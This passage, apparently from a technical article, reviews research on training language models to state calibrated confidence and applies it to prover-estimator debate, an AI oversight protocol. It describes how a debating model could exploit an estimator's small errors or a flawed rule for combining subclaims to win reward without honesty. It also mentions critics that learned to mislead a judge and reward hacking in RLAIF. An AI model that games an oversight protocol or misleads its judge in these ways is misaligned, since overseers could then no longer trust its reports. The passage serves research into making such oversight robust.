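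| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 37%, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50, as happens when a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did but were poorly calibrated, so recalibrating them on labelled questions might have closed much of the gap in calibration error.

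RLCR's advantage was smaller when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier also reached 0.10 and had a better AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). RLCR matched that AUROC after a short warm-up on written analyses of uncertainty, but the warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Without its written analysis, the HotpotQA model's calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

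### When the reward doesn't change the confidence

The method doesn't automatically work with other models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia with a similar reward. In the longest run (437 steps), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached a calibration error of 0.031. The paper describes the reinforcement-learning runs as lightly tuned, so they show only that a reward like this doesn't guarantee calibration.

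*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. In this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes. If it states 0.92 in all 32 responses to a question, the rewards differ only by whether the answer is right, so comparing them can't favour a lower number. If the model states a confidence below 0.8 in one response out of a thousand, only about 3% of questions will have such a response among their 32.

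Other work explores different training signals. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing the written number with an output that gradients can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) separate learning to be calibrated from learning to answer. The latter uses a model's answers from different stages of its training as examples, which resembles Bob's task of keeping up with a changing Alice.

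*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to training on subclaims. Its main reward compares the confidence expressed in each sentence with a reference confidence. Matching the reference doesn't guarantee matching the truth, so the total reward also includes a Brier term and a correctness term. As in the earlier work on confidence in long texts, no opponent chooses the sentences.

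### Subclaims chosen by an opponent

Unlike RLCR, Bob needs no correctness term, because Alice writes the claims and he can't improve his score by making them false. The separate classifier in the table resembles Bob more closely than RLCR does, because it rates answers that another model wrote. It also started from a 7B model, about the size of Guan and Hou's largest. Its calibration error of 0.07 suggests that neither supervised training nor model size was the only obstacle in their experiment. However, the classifier rated answers to clear questions, which a program could check by exact match, not subclaims that had drifted from their parent.

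The calibration itself transfers less well. RLCR's error was 0.03 on questions like those used in training and 0.21 on the other sets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. In a debate, every update to Alice can change the kind of subclaim Bob sees. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may have generalised better than the classifier because its confidence had to keep adapting as its answers improved. If so, regular training against a changing Alice might help Bob too, but no experiment has shown this.

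The Brier score also penalizes Bob's small errors by less than Alice can gain from them. If Bob is off by 0.05, his expected Brier penalty rises by 0.0025. If Alice knows the direction of the error, she gains 0.05 at full weight, nearly as much as the 0.0625 that an honest Alice gained from an honest Bob in the example of the four functions. If Bob's expected Brier score is 0.01 above the best possible, he could be off by 0.1 on every claim. His training curve could therefore look almost converged while Alice could still gain a good deal from his errors.

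The experimenter should also score Bob on the subclaims that the current Alice pursues rather than on a random sample, and check his errors separately for each kind of claim she can recognise.

### Labels, subclaims and the order of training

RLCR could use 20,000 training questions because each had a reference answer, which subclaims in a real debate lack. In a debate with three levels of ten subclaims, Bob gives 30 probabilities but a human checks only one claim, so 20,000 human verdicts would require 20,000 debates. Labels from a stronger model are easier to get and reasonable in an experiment, but if a stronger model could reliably label every subclaim, the debate would be largely unnecessary.

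Guan and Hou propose to settle the labels before training anything. They would start with final claims that a program can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, or with synthetic tasks that have known answers. They would then collect subclaims from an untrained prover, measure how well each fits its parent claim, and keep the coherent ones. The estimator would train on this fixed set until its score improves on subclaims it hasn't seen.

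A measure of coherence should test whether the whole set of subclaims, combined by the agreed rule, settles the parent. Guan and Hou suggest comparing the meanings of the parent and the subclaim, or testing whether one implies the other. But two sentences about the same event can be very similar even if neither supports the other, and a useful subclaim needn't imply its parent on its own, as in the example of the pilot.

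If the rule for combining subclaims is wrong, Alice can profit without knowing anything that Bob doesn't. Suppose Bob correctly gives a false claim a probability of 0. Alice says this is too low and offers two true but irrelevant subclaims, with the rule that the claim is true if both of them are. An honest Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 1. The rule then implies that the false claim is true, and Alice collects the full reward for inconsistency at that level. The soundness proof excludes this case by assuming that the rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaims have their true values. When the claims are written in ordinary language, someone has to enforce that assumption. One way is to add a subclaim, "these statements together establish the claim", which Bob can rate like any other.

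After training the estimator alone, Guan and Hou would freeze it and train the prover, restricted to a few types of subclaim, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction. They would then train both models, with many estimator updates for each prover update. Freezing the estimator makes the prover's rewards easier to learn from, but the prover may just learn the estimator's fixed weaknesses, so its success in that stage would be little evidence that it had become honest. The last stage of the plan covers debates with deep arguments and hidden flaws, the problem that prover-estimator debate was meant to solve. The original experiment did not test such debates.

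The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't use estimates, but it would still need subclaims that settle their parent claim and a reliable verdict on the last subclaim.

Reinforcement learning has worked better in simpler debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept the judge's performance from declining during training and raised the answering model's peak accuracy. It used more capable models than an earlier experiment in which critics had learned to mislead the judge. But its second debater attacks every solution as strongly as it can, whether or not the solution is correct, so the results offer no evidence about learning calibrated probabilities.

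No newer trained version of prover-estimator debate is known. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still lists the protocol as a theoretical proposal, and its examples of trained debaters come from debates in which a judge decides the winner.
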